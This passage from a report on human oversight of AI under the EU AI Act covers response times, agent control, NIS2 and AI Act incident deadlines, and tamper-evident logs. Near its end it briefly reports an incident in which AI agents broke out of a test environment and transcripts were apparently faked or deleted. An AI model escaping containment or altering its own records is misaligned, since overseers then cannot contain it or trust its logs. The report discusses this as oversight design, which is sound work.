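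It is therefore better to compare the window with a slow response time, such as the 95th percentile (the time that 95 out of 100 responses do not exceed). The AI Act does not prescribe that figure. One late response in 20 may be tolerable for a ranked list that somebody can correct the next day, but far too many for contaminated water. The window also varies, so a cautious company compares its slow responses with the shortest window it expects, such as when the pressure is already highest.

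Adding up the slowest plausible time for each step tends to overstate the total, since a person is rarely slow at everything. But a tired operator may be slow at noticing, diagnosing and acting, all on the same night. Timing the whole sequence avoids guessing how likely these delays are to occur together.

### When there are too many cases

For the recruiter, time runs short because of the number of applications. Suppose the hotel group receives 400 applications a day across all its hotels during its spring hiring season, and two overseers each have six hours a day to review what the system has done with them. Together they have 720 minutes, or 1.8 minutes per application.

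If a proper review takes six minutes, including comparing the application with its score, the two overseers can review 120 applicants a day. The other 280 go unreviewed, which adds up to 1,400 over a five-day week. Reviewing everyone would take 2,400 minutes a day and require seven overseers instead of two.

The group may not have to hire five more people, because the AI Act does not require a human to review every output. It could use some of the 120 reviews for the random sample from the bottom of the list and leave the rest to the monthly pattern check. But it can't claim that two people reviewed 400 applications a day, and anyone with access to the system's logs can check this by doing the same division.

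The five minutes allowed for diagnosis are enough only if the control-room operator has nothing else to do. If a new alarm arrives every four minutes and each takes her five, she falls further and further behind, and an important alarm may wait behind eight others. EEMUA 191, an industrial guide to alarm systems, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in normal operation. A company whose operators receive many more than that should reduce the number of alarms before it relies on their response times.

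### EU rules that do set times

Two sets of rules that apply in the EU are examples of more specific law, though neither governs the water company or the hotel group.

The first concerns algorithmic trading, in which software buys and sells securities by itself. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is the financial equivalent of halting in a safe state. It must review and test these arrangements every year.

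The five-second limit in this regulation covers only the alert. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", in the words the European Commission originally adopted, which set no specific time limit. The regulation addresses the approval problem by requiring firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Its chapter on *General Organisational Requirements* also requires compliance staff to be in contact at all times with someone who has access to the kill function, or to have access themselves. The water company could copy both rules, even if it only wants its operator to be able to call for help.

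The second set of rules covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on a motorway. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the original version in the EU's Official Journal, allowed this only up to 60 km/h. The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows it up to 130 km/h. When the driver has to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must intensify the warning within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts bringing itself to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure.

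| | Algorithmic trading | Automated lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit on the machine** | Alert within 5 seconds of the event | Stronger warning within 4 seconds of the demand |
| **Time for the person** | No number | Normally at least 10 seconds |
| **Protection that needs no response** | Preset limits block orders, and repeated executions disable the trading system | The car stops by itself |
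| **Restart** | A designated member of staff re-enables the trading system | Only after the driver restarts the engine |

The driving regulation comes close to making the inequality a legal requirement. Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the system must issue its takeover demand early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never reacts. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. Unless the car slows down earlier, the system must therefore issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead.

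When a collision is imminent, the driver has no time to act, so the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. It assigns the driver only tasks that can wait ten seconds.

Regulation of both trading and driverless cars is still developing. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing in February that complements the trading rules and discusses AI. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method.

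### How long people need to take over

Some drivers can take much longer than the typical driver to take back control of an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers did this on a motorway when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading, but the slowest response took more than 25 seconds. A ten-second wait, though ample for the typical driver, would have been too short for the slowest, so the car has to be able to stop itself.

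The drivers had no reason to hurry, so these times may exaggerate the delay in an emergency. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster when the situation is urgent, and more slowly when they are holding a phone or tablet. Drivers who have put their hands on the wheel are not necessarily in control yet. In a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

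Drivers' takeover times, which are measured in seconds, don't apply to a control room. A driver told to take over already knows what to do, but the pump operator has to work out what is wrong, which can take much longer than the physical action. The crew of Air France flight 447 had less than four and a half minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the crash, and according to the French investigators they never understood that the plane had stalled. German nuclear engineers have traditionally designed reactors so that automatic systems control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action.

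By that standard, five minutes to diagnose a stuck sensor at 3 a.m. looks optimistic. It may still be realistic, because pumps are simpler than reactors and the operator is allowed to halt the software on suspicion alone, but the company has to measure how long its operators take.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American securities firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in detail.

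Knight meant to install new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one. When the market opened at 9:30, that server activated an old function that kept sending orders because it did not register that the customers' orders had already been filled. To fill 212 small customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

After the market opened at 9:30, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, too fast for people to keep up. But the first detectable sign had come around 8:01, when an internal system began sending emails that named the error. Staff received 97 of them before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and people generally did not read them when they arrived. Knight therefore had about an hour and a half to intervene before the losses began, but missed that chance because it did not detect the error.

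Knight lost more time trying to understand the problem. While the orders were going out, its engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old function there too and made the losses worse. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading.

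A stop control that halted all trading without anyone first diagnosing the fault would have saved most of the money. This supports the water company's rule that an operator may halt the software before she knows the cause.

### Faults that nobody can interrupt

Some harm happens too quickly for any overseer. If the pump software shuts a valve abruptly, the moving water has to stop, and the pressure rises by approximately

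Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of water, a the speed of the pressure wave in the pipe and Δv the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kg/m³, a wave speed of 1,000 m/s and water that was flowing at 1 m/s, the increase is a million pascals, or 10 bar. The wave reaches the end of a three-kilometre main in three seconds. An operator can't do anything useful in that time, however well the company has trained her.

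Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, suggest matching the form of human control to the task. AI would act without routine human involvement where people are physically too slow, as in balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, provided the design makes this safe. People would supervise steady operation, approve high-consequence steps such as restoring a service, and set the goals and limits in a crisis. For the water company, the division would be roughly as follows.

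| Time before harm | Example | What can work |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A valve closes abruptly | A fixed limit on valve speed, and relief valves |
| Minutes | A stuck sensor makes the pumps speed up | The operator halts the software, with an automatic cut-out as backup |
| Hours or days | Low evening pressure in one district | The operator overrides the setting, and engineers review the pattern |
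| As long as the company chooses | The network restarts after a failure | The operator approves each step before the software takes it |

A simple controller outside the AI system should enforce the limit on valve speed. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report by the standards bodies ISO and IEC on this kind of arrangement, in which non-AI safety functions surround AI-controlled equipment.

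### AI agents and the control that Article 14 assumes

AI agents make the problem of speed more general. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions of its own, such as sending emails or changing records, without asking a person each time. Even if every action is slow enough to follow, the number of actions before anyone intervenes can be large:

actions before the halt = actions per minute × response time in minutes

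Suppose the hotel group lets an agent write to applicants, and the agent sends 20 rejections a minute. If the recruiter needs 12 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, 240 people will already have received a rejection.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) assumes an overseer can follow an AI agent's relevant behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. They give several reasons why such control is hard to establish. Agents may work at superhuman speed and scale and interact with other agents, and people understand little of how they reach decisions. An emergency switch triggered by certain events works only if someone has anticipated those events, and agents often meet new situations. Restoring an earlier state requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Close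 supervision is also expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

The point about emergency switches applies to automatic ones, whereas a person who presses a stop button can react to something nobody foresaw. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to make that possible. But the argument about speed still holds, because a stop button is of little use to someone who notices the fault 240 emails later. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of several interacting agents.

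Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise how the Act divides work between provider and deployer. The provider must specify oversight measures, but they read Article 26 as not clearly obliging the deployer to carry them out. This reading seems too generous to deployers, since Article 26(1) binds them to the instructions that contain those measures. But Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the provider of an agent may lack information, since it often builds on another company's model and the Act does not guarantee it detailed insight into how that model behaves.

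### Acting before the agent does

There are four main replies to the argument, and all of them move part of the human decision to a point before the harm.

The simplest option is to require approval before action. If the agent cannot send a rejection until the recruiter confirms it, her response time no longer matters, because no rejection goes out while she decides. But at 400 rejections a day, the workload calculation applies again, and she will probably start confirming them without reading them. Approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

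Preset limits restrict what the agent can do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends this into a fuller account of oversight in advance. The person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the document. In the paper's example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. Each meeting it declines looks reasonable, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students. Checking single decisions would not reveal this pattern, and the week's decisions can be measured against the priority of supervising students only if the leader stated that priority beforehand.

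An automatic cut-out stops the system when it crosses a threshold. The European trading rules require one that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it disabled until a designated person re-enables it. The hotel group's agent could similarly lose access to the mailbox after 50 rejections in an hour.

A cut-out protects only if a hurried person cannot click it away. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up of 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible, and the bank sold shares worth $1.4 billion before he cancelled the rest. Share prices in the Nordic countries briefly collapsed. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes that ESMA's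 2026 briefing draws on a supervisory review that followed this crash and gives guidance on "hard" and "soft" blocks. A soft block is a warning that the user can override, which is not possible with a hard block.

The fourth reply is to slow the system down. If it sent two emails a minute, 24 rejections would go out during the 12 minutes the recruiter takes to respond, instead of 240. If it held every email for 30 minutes, none would go out, because she could empty the queue first. The delay would do the applicants almost no harm. It would not suit an agent that trades shares or balances a power grid, because such agents are used for their speed.

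All four replies reduce the agent's autonomy, as Gardhouse and colleagues predict. That is a commercial objection, and Article 14 has no exception for systems that oversight would make less profitable.

### Whether an automatic cut-out counts as human oversight

The wording of Article 14(1) suggests that an automatic cut-out, triggered at a threshold an engineer set in advance, is not enough, because natural persons must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign people to oversee the system, which would be unnecessary if a cut-out were enough.

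On the other hand, Article 14(3) treats measures that the provider builds into the system as oversight measures, and recital 73 expressly mentions constraints that the system cannot override. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. It would also not make sense to read Article 14 as requiring a person to react to a pressure wave within three seconds, because the only effective protection, an automatic one, would then not count as oversight.

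Baum and colleagues argue that oversight in advance is compatible with Article 14, and they match their requirements to the abilities listed in paragraph 4. The match is good for understanding and monitoring the system, but weaker for the ability to override an output "in any particular situation". For overriding, they rely partly on tripwires and handovers to bring a person back in, and a tripwire exists only if somebody foresaw the situation. Gardhouse and colleagues raise the same difficulty about emergency switches. Baum and colleagues present oversight in advance as a complement to live intervention, so they do not claim that limits alone would satisfy the article.

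No court has ruled on whether an automatic cut-out counts as human oversight, but the most defensible view is that it does when people remain in charge of it. The overseer should know what the thresholds are and why they were chosen, learn at once when the cut-out trips, be able to halt the system earlier, and decide whether it may start again. Someone should also check regularly that the thresholds still suit the system. A cut-out that resets itself, or that nobody at the company knows about, may be good engineering but is hard to describe as oversight by a natural person.

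A deployer that sets the limits itself would become a provider under Article 25 if writing such an agenda for an agent amounts to a substantial modification. Baum and colleagues leave open whether it could. Using settings that the provider has already foreseen and documented is safer.

They also warn that documented limits and inspection schedules can create an illusion of control. In their view, current agents do not yet appear to meet the conditions for effective oversight in advance, and an organisation that needs such oversight for a high-risk agent but can't get it should postpone using the agent. This fits the Act, because people cannot effectively oversee a system when they are too slow to stop a serious harm and nobody can specify limits that would prevent it.

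### A timed drill

An organisation can find out whether its overseers are fast enough by timing them. The drill has to cover the whole sequence, from the first sign to the safe state, and the water company could run it like this:

1. Engineers calculate the intervention window for each fault on the company's list, before anyone has seen a result. The company also writes down its standard, for example that 95% of responses must fit inside the shortest window.
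2. The drill leader replays a recorded night on the training copy of the control desk and inserts a fault at a time the operator does not know. The clock starts when the first abnormal reading becomes visible, even if no alarm has sounded.
3. An observer notes when the alarm appears, when the operator first reacts to it, when she says what she suspects, when she decides to stop, when any approval arrives and when she operates the control.
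4. The company measures the last step on the real network, with the same precautions as in the drill that tests authority. The training copy cannot show how long real pumps take to settle.
5. The leader repeats the drill under worse conditions, such as the end of a night shift, a second alarm or a duty manager who does not answer the phone.

Some sessions should contain no fault. Otherwise, the fastest operator may be the one who halts the software at every minor irregularity. Measuring both the catch rate and the false override rate would reveal this.

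Suppose the company runs 20 drills for the stuck sensor and adds the settling time to each. The total response times, in minutes, are 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11, 12, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14, 14, 17 and 21. Two responses missed the 15-minute window and the 95th percentile is 17 minutes, so the control room fails its own standard, even though the average is 11.7 minutes.

The separate times show what to fix. If both late operators spent six minutes trying to reach the duty manager, although their mandate did not require it, the company has to clarify the mandate. If they spent the time comparing sensors, a display that shows neighbouring readings side by side may help more than another training course. If the alarm came late, training will not fix that delay.

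Twenty drills are too few to rule out a problem, because even if all 20 responses had been in time, the true share of late ones could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To support a claim that fewer than 5% are late, a control room needs 59 timely responses in a row, the same number as for planted errors. With a few drills a month, it can reach that number in a year or two if the system stays the same, but it should restart the count after a major update. In the meantime, an automatic cut-out set to act shortly before the window closes protects the network when the operator is slow.

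The hotel group can time 30 careful reviews to find out whether six minutes is realistic, then divide the hours its overseers actually have by the time the slower reviews take to see how many they can do. To test how quickly it can stop the whole ranking, it can give a recruiter an invented complaint from an applicant with a career gap and count the days until someone has switched the ranking off in every hotel. If that takes eight days and invitations normally go out after three, the group should hold back its invitations until somebody has checked the list.

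## Deadlines for suspending a system and reporting an incident

After the water company's operator halts the pump software, the company may have to report what happened. Article 26(5) of the AI Act sets out whom a deployer must inform about a dangerous system and when it must suspend its use. If the water supply has failed, NIS2 also requires a series of reports with fixed deadlines.

### What Article 26(5) requires

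The text on the European Commission's page takes the deployer through three steps:

1. It monitors the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, passes information to the provider.
2. If it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions, it informs the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspends use. (The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act's rules on AI systems.)
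3. If it has identified a serious incident, it immediately informs the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities.

In step 2, "without undue delay" applies to informing people, and the Act sets no separate time limit for the suspension. But it would make little sense to warn an authority about a system and keep running it, so the suspension should come no later than the warning. The Act makes no exception for essential services and does not specify when the deployer may start using the system again.

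Step 3 does not mention suspension, but a serious incident will nearly always give the deployer reason to consider that the system presents a risk, which also triggers step 2. The exception is an accident that the deployer caused by ignoring the instructions. In that case the deployer has broken Article 26(1), and the remedy is to follow the instructions.

### How much suspicion is enough

The phrase "reason to consider" sets a low threshold, because the deployer needs only a reason to think that the system *may* present a risk, not proof or even a probability above 50%. The test also seems to be objective, so a deployer that had the evidence can't defend itself by saying that nobody drew the conclusion, especially as it had a duty to monitor.

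Article 79(1) takes its concept of risk from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, where it covers products that could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for their intended purpose. An error rate that the provider has disclosed and the deployer has accepted is therefore not automatically a reason to suspend. If the ranking software's instructions state that it misreads two CVs in 100, the hotel group need not write to the authority about each misread CV, but it should write if it finds that the software misreads 15 in 100.

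A pattern in the rankings can give the group reason to consider that a system poses a risk, even before anyone has explained the pattern. Suppose 60 of 400 applicants have a career gap and none of them is in the top 30. If gaps made no difference to the ranking, four or five would normally be there, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. A lawful reason, such as a job that requires recent experience, could explain the result. Unless the group can quickly find such a reason, it has reason to consider that the system endangers applicants' fundamental rights, which Article 79(1) also protects.

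The threshold for suspending a system should still be higher than for pressing the stop button, which for the pump software was a suspicion of just 1%. If every halt required a letter to the authority, managers would soon discourage halts. A sensible rule would keep the software off while engineers look for a harmless explanation, and treat the matter as a reason to suspend if they don't find one within a day. The Act doesn't set this one-day limit, but the limit matters because other waterworks may be running the same software.

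Replacing a faulty part does not always fix the underlying problem. If a sensor stuck and the software kept speeding up the pumps, a new sensor would remove the immediate cause, but the software would respond the same way if another sensor stuck.

### The provider's deadlines

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms listed in Article 3(49). Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The time limit depends on the harm, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page.

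| Harm | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The limit is also two days for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. All these periods are maximums, and the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

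The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with the wish to repair the software quickly. The water company should therefore copy the logs and record the software version before letting the provider install an update.

The periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The words "where applicable" may refer only to a deployer that reports in the provider's place. They could also mean that the provider's reporting period starts when the deployer becomes aware, in which case a water company that waits a day before calling its provider leaves the provider only one of its two days to report. The Act does not specify which reading is correct, which is another reason for deployers to call immediately.

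Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has no practical effect until the classification rules begin to apply in December 2027, even though legislators did not postpone the article itself in July 2026.

### The draft guidance of September 2025

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the most detailed official reading of these duties, interprets "immediately" in Article 26(5) as within 24 hours. If a deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 26(5) applies Article 73 to the deployer with the necessary changes. The Commission would treat a provider that does not answer within 24 hours as unreachable.

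A deployer that used both 24-hour allowances, one to contact the provider and one to wait for an answer, would have no time left within the two-day limit to write the report. For critical infrastructure incidents, it should therefore start drafting while it waits.

The draft also explains when a disruption is irreversible. Signs include a need to rebuild physical infrastructure, the loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available, and contamination of water, soil or air. By this standard, a water outage of a few hours would not be a serious incident of this kind, but it could be if the water in the pipes were contaminated. If it is still unclear after two days whether an incident qualifies, the European Commission expects an initial report anyway.

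On fundamental rights, the draft is narrower than the Act's wording and would require a report only where an infringement significantly interferes with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The hotel group's ranking is similar but not identical, because it marks candidates down for career gaps, which affects women indirectly. The group would be unwise to rely on that difference as a reason not to report.

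Another passage excludes incidents caused by users' "unexpected errors". A provider might argue that the operator's failure to notice a stuck sensor was such an error. This would be weak, because Article 14 treats overseers' over-reliance on the system as an expected problem, and the burst would not have happened without the software's commands.

The European Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents still appeared to be a draft as of early December 2026. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but it published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives 2 August 2026 as the expected date for the final version to apply. The website of Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, already gives the postponed dates for high-risk systems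 but still lists the reporting guidance as a draft.

### The three reports under NIS2

Article 23 of NIS2 requires essential and important entities to report every significant incident. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the organisation's services or financial loss to it, or considerable damage to other people. Entities send the reports to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or to another authority chosen by the member state.

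- **Early warning**, within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. The organisation states whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
- **Incident notification**, within 72 hours of becoming aware. It updates the warning and adds a first assessment of severity and impact.
- **Final report**, within one month of submitting the notification. It covers the likely cause, the impact and the measures taken. If the incident is still going on, the organisation sends a progress report instead and the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

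Where appropriate, the organisation must also tell its customers without undue delay. Under Article 23 of NIS2, notifying does not in itself increase the organisation's liability, but Articles 26 and 73 of the AI Act contain no such provision.

### Whether a fault without an attacker is an incident

NIS2 defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data, or of services that network and information systems offer or make accessible. An incident need not be an attack, since the definition does not mention an attacker and the organisation uses the early warning to indicate whether it suspects a malicious act.

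A stuck sensor fits the definition because its false readings compromise the integrity of the data. An AI model that receives correct readings and still gives a bad command is a harder case, since nobody has altered any data. It still fits if the pumps stop delivering water, which makes the service unavailable. Customers get their water from pipes, but NIS2 counts any device that automatically processes digital data as a network and information system, and such devices run the water company's pumps. The European Commission evidently agrees, because its draft discusses NIS2 reports about disruptions caused by AI malfunctions.

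Suppose instead that the operator halts the software in time and nothing bursts. Under the AI Act there is no serious incident, because no listed harm has occurred, although the company may still have to suspend the system and warn the authority. NIS2 is less certain. The false readings had already compromised the data and could have led to a severe disruption, which suggests a significant incident. But the company could also call it a "near miss", which NIS2 allows organisations to report voluntarily. The company would be sensible to ask the national authority beforehand how it would classify such a case.

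### The exception in Article 73(9)

Article 73(9) narrows the AI Act's reporting duty where other EU laws already require similar reports. For some Annex III systems, only breaches of fundamental rights obligations remain reportable under the Act, so the two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents does not apply.

Under the European Commission's draft, what providers must report depends on the sector. The Commission concludes that providers of AI systems for water, energy, road traffic and digital infrastructure need to report only violations of fundamental rights, because these sectors are subject to NIS2 and the CER Directive. One of its examples of such a violation is a system for rationing electricity that systematically cuts off low-income areas.

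The Act's wording instead covers systems placed on the market or put into service "by providers that are subject to" equivalent reporting duties. The provider itself must therefore have such duties, and it is not enough that its customer has them. A software house that sells pump control to waterworks is not itself a water supplier. It may fall under NIS2 for another reason, for instance as a managed service provider, but its duty would then concern disruptions of its own services, and it is doubtful whether that duty is equivalent.

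The Commission's reading would spare everyone a second report on the same incident, but it would leave the two-day deadline for infrastructure disruptions with almost nothing to apply to, because the systems most likely to cause them are in these sectors. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier part of the same draft, which says that a provider that learns of a customer's NIS2 report about a failure of its AI system should treat the failure as a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible. That advice would have little purpose if the provider never had to report such incidents. The literal reading is therefore safer, at least until the final guidance appears.

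The exception has a limited effect on the deployer. It limits notifications under Article 73, but the water company's duty to inform the provider and the authorities comes from Article 26(5), which has no such exception. The exception could help the company only when the provider is unreachable and Article 73 applies to the company itself. The company could then argue that it is the one subject to NIS2 and has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. That argument is defensible, but relying on it would save the company one report at the risk of missing a two-day deadline.

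A waterworks that develops its own pump software is the clearest case for the exception, because it is both the provider and the NIS2 entity.

### One night at the water company

In this invented case, the pump software reacts to a stuck sensor on the night of Wednesday 11 October 2028. The operator halts the software two minutes too late, and 40,000 people lose their water supply. The table cautiously counts two days as 48 hours.

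| Time | What happens or falls due | Who has to know what |
|---|---|---|
| **Wed 11 Oct, 02:10** | The sensor sticks and the software starts to speed up the pumps | Nobody has noticed yet |
| **02:25** | An unprotected main bursts | The operator sees the pressure collapse |
| **02:27** | The operator halts the software | The duty manager learns of the halt straight afterwards |
| **02:31** | The operator records that a district has no water and that the software had raised the pump speeds | The duty manager and the IT security team learn both facts, and the company warns its customers |
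| **08:00** | Engineers trace the burst to the software and find that part of the main needs rebuilding. The company suspends the system | The provider learns this first, then the distributor and the market surveillance authority |
| **Thu 12 Oct, 02:31** | Limit for the NIS2 early warning | The CSIRT learns that the supply has failed and whether the company suspects an attack |
| **Fri 13 Oct, 02:31** | Limit for the provider's report under the AI Act | The market surveillance authority learns how the software probably caused the disruption |
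| **Sat 14 Oct, 02:31** | Limit for the NIS2 notification, which the company sends on Friday afternoon | The CSIRT learns how severe the incident is and how many people it affects |
| **Fri 20 Oct** | Seven days after the latest date for the provider's report | The market surveillance authority must have taken appropriate measures |
| **Mon 13 Nov** | Limit for the NIS2 final report, one month after the notification | The CSIRT learns the cause and what the company has changed |

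As a critical entity, the company may also have to notify the authority responsible for the CER Directive within 24 hours. This may require a separate report, depending on how its government has organised the two regimes.

The deadlines run from the entry at 02:31. Neither law defines when an organisation becomes "aware" of an incident, but it would be risky for the company to count from 08:00, when its engineers confirmed the cause. The company had assigned the operator to notice such incidents, and by 02:31 she knew that the supply had failed and had reason to connect the failure with the software. Under NIS2, awareness does not depend on knowing the cause, because the early warning is due whether or not anyone can explain the incident.

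Her record should separate what she saw from what she concluded. "02:31, no pressure at three stations, software had raised pumps 2 and 3" is more useful than "02:31, AI failure", which may be wrong. The control room's clock and the software's log must also show the same time, or the company cannot put the events in order.

The record has to reach someone who can send the reports. If the night shift ends at 06:00 and the operator leaves her notes at the desk, the company could lose most of its first day. The mandate that lets her halt the software should name the person who receives her record and decides the same morning which authorities to inform.

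If the provider does not answer, the company has even less time. If it calls and emails the provider at 08:15 on Wednesday and gets no reply, the provider counts as unreachable under the Commission's test from 08:15 on Thursday. The company then has about 18 hours to submit the provider's report itself. It can check in advance how likely this is by calling the provider's emergency number at 03:00.

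### The proposed single reporting point

The Commission's wider Digital Omnibus, presented in November 2025, would let companies report a cyber incident once through a single EU portal run by ENISA. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the thresholds, deadlines and recipients of NIS2 reports would stay the same. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws the proposal would affect, including NIS2, the GDPR and the CER Directive. The list does not include the AI Act, which the industry association DIGITALEUROPE wants legislators to add.

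Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments consider a single EU portal complex and a possible risk to national security. In October 2026, the member states agreed on a position that replaces the portal with one entry point per country and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

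The European Parliament has no position yet, so negotiations cannot begin. In early December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that the Parliament's internal talks had paused because of disagreements within its largest group, the EPP. Common templates for NIS2 reports, a smaller improvement, may come sooner. The member states' NIS cooperation group has agreed on them and the Commission plans to adopt them formally, according to Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2*.

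### Whether the reports are duplicates

Companies complain that they have to describe the same event several times just when they are busiest. In the timeline, for example, the water company has to inform its provider, a distributor, its customers and at least two authorities within two days, while its staff run the pumps by hand and repair a main. Anyone filling in forms that night can't help restore the supply, and three accounts written in a hurry may contradict each other.

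But the recipients use the information differently. A CSIRT can help rule out an intruder and warn other organisations about an attack, but it has no power over the design of pump software. The market surveillance authority has that power and can make the provider correct a fault at every waterworks that uses the product. If only the CSIRT heard about the burst main, another city might not learn of the fault until its own main burst. The triggers for reporting also differ. The hotel group's unfair ranking is a matter for the market surveillance authority and would not interest a cybersecurity team.

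A shared portal would also be an attractive target for attackers, because it would hold details of every organisation currently dealing with an incident. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because most companies already send these reports to the authorities of only one member state, as CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, points out.

The complaint is therefore a better argument against separate forms than against separate recipients. A single national form that sends each authority the parts it needs would remove most of the repetition and still report the product fault to the authority that can have it corrected. The form would also have to cover the AI Act to be of much use to the water company.

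Until such a form exists, the company can write its own. One page listing the times, the district and number of customers affected, the software version and the suspected cause would cover most of the information needed for the early warning and the message to the provider. After a drill, the duty manager can practise filling it in from the operator's notes and check whether anything is missing.

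## What a deployer must be able to prove, and what failure costs

An authority investigating the burst main has to rely on documents such as logs, the operator's mandate, training records and drill results. The AI Act requires deployers to keep only a few of these, so a deployer could have all the required documents and still be unable to show that its overseer could do the job.

### The records the AI Act requires

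Most of these duties are in Articles 26 and 27 of the consolidated text of July 2026, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. Article 86 also gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation. The table applies these provisions to the two example systems.

| Duty | Water company's pump software | Hotel group's ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Yes | Yes |
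| Tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them | Probably not, unless it also assesses the operators | Yes, if employees can apply for the vacancies |
| Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them | No, it only sets pumps and valves | Yes, every applicant |
| Explain the system's role in a decision to an affected person who asks | No, Article 86 exempts critical infrastructure | Yes, if the decision significantly affects the applicant |
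| Register the system's use in the EU database (public authorities only) | No, critical infrastructure systems go into national registers | No |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | No | No |

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, though other laws, especially data protection law, may set a different period. Six months can be too short to prove a pattern that emerges slowly. If the hotel group notices after a year that its software gives lower scores to applicants with career gaps, the logs from the first half of that year may be gone. The group could delete the CVs but keep the scores and the length of each career gap for longer, without names.

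Logs record what the system did, but not necessarily what the overseer did. Article 12 requires a system to record who checked its results only if the system is used for remote biometric identification. Unless the pump software logs the operator's interventions, the water company has to record them itself.

The deployer should also be able to show that nobody changed the record afterwards. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a method for AI agents that would also work for a control room. A computer calculates a short code, called a hash, from each important record and deposits the hash with an outside service. If anyone later alters the record, it no longer matches the deposited hash. Brömme was responding to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts.

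The method proves only that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time. The record may have been false or incomplete from the start. A hash of the recruiter's approval shows that she clicked "approve" before the invitation went out, but not that she read the application. Brömme states these limits and has not tested the design.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

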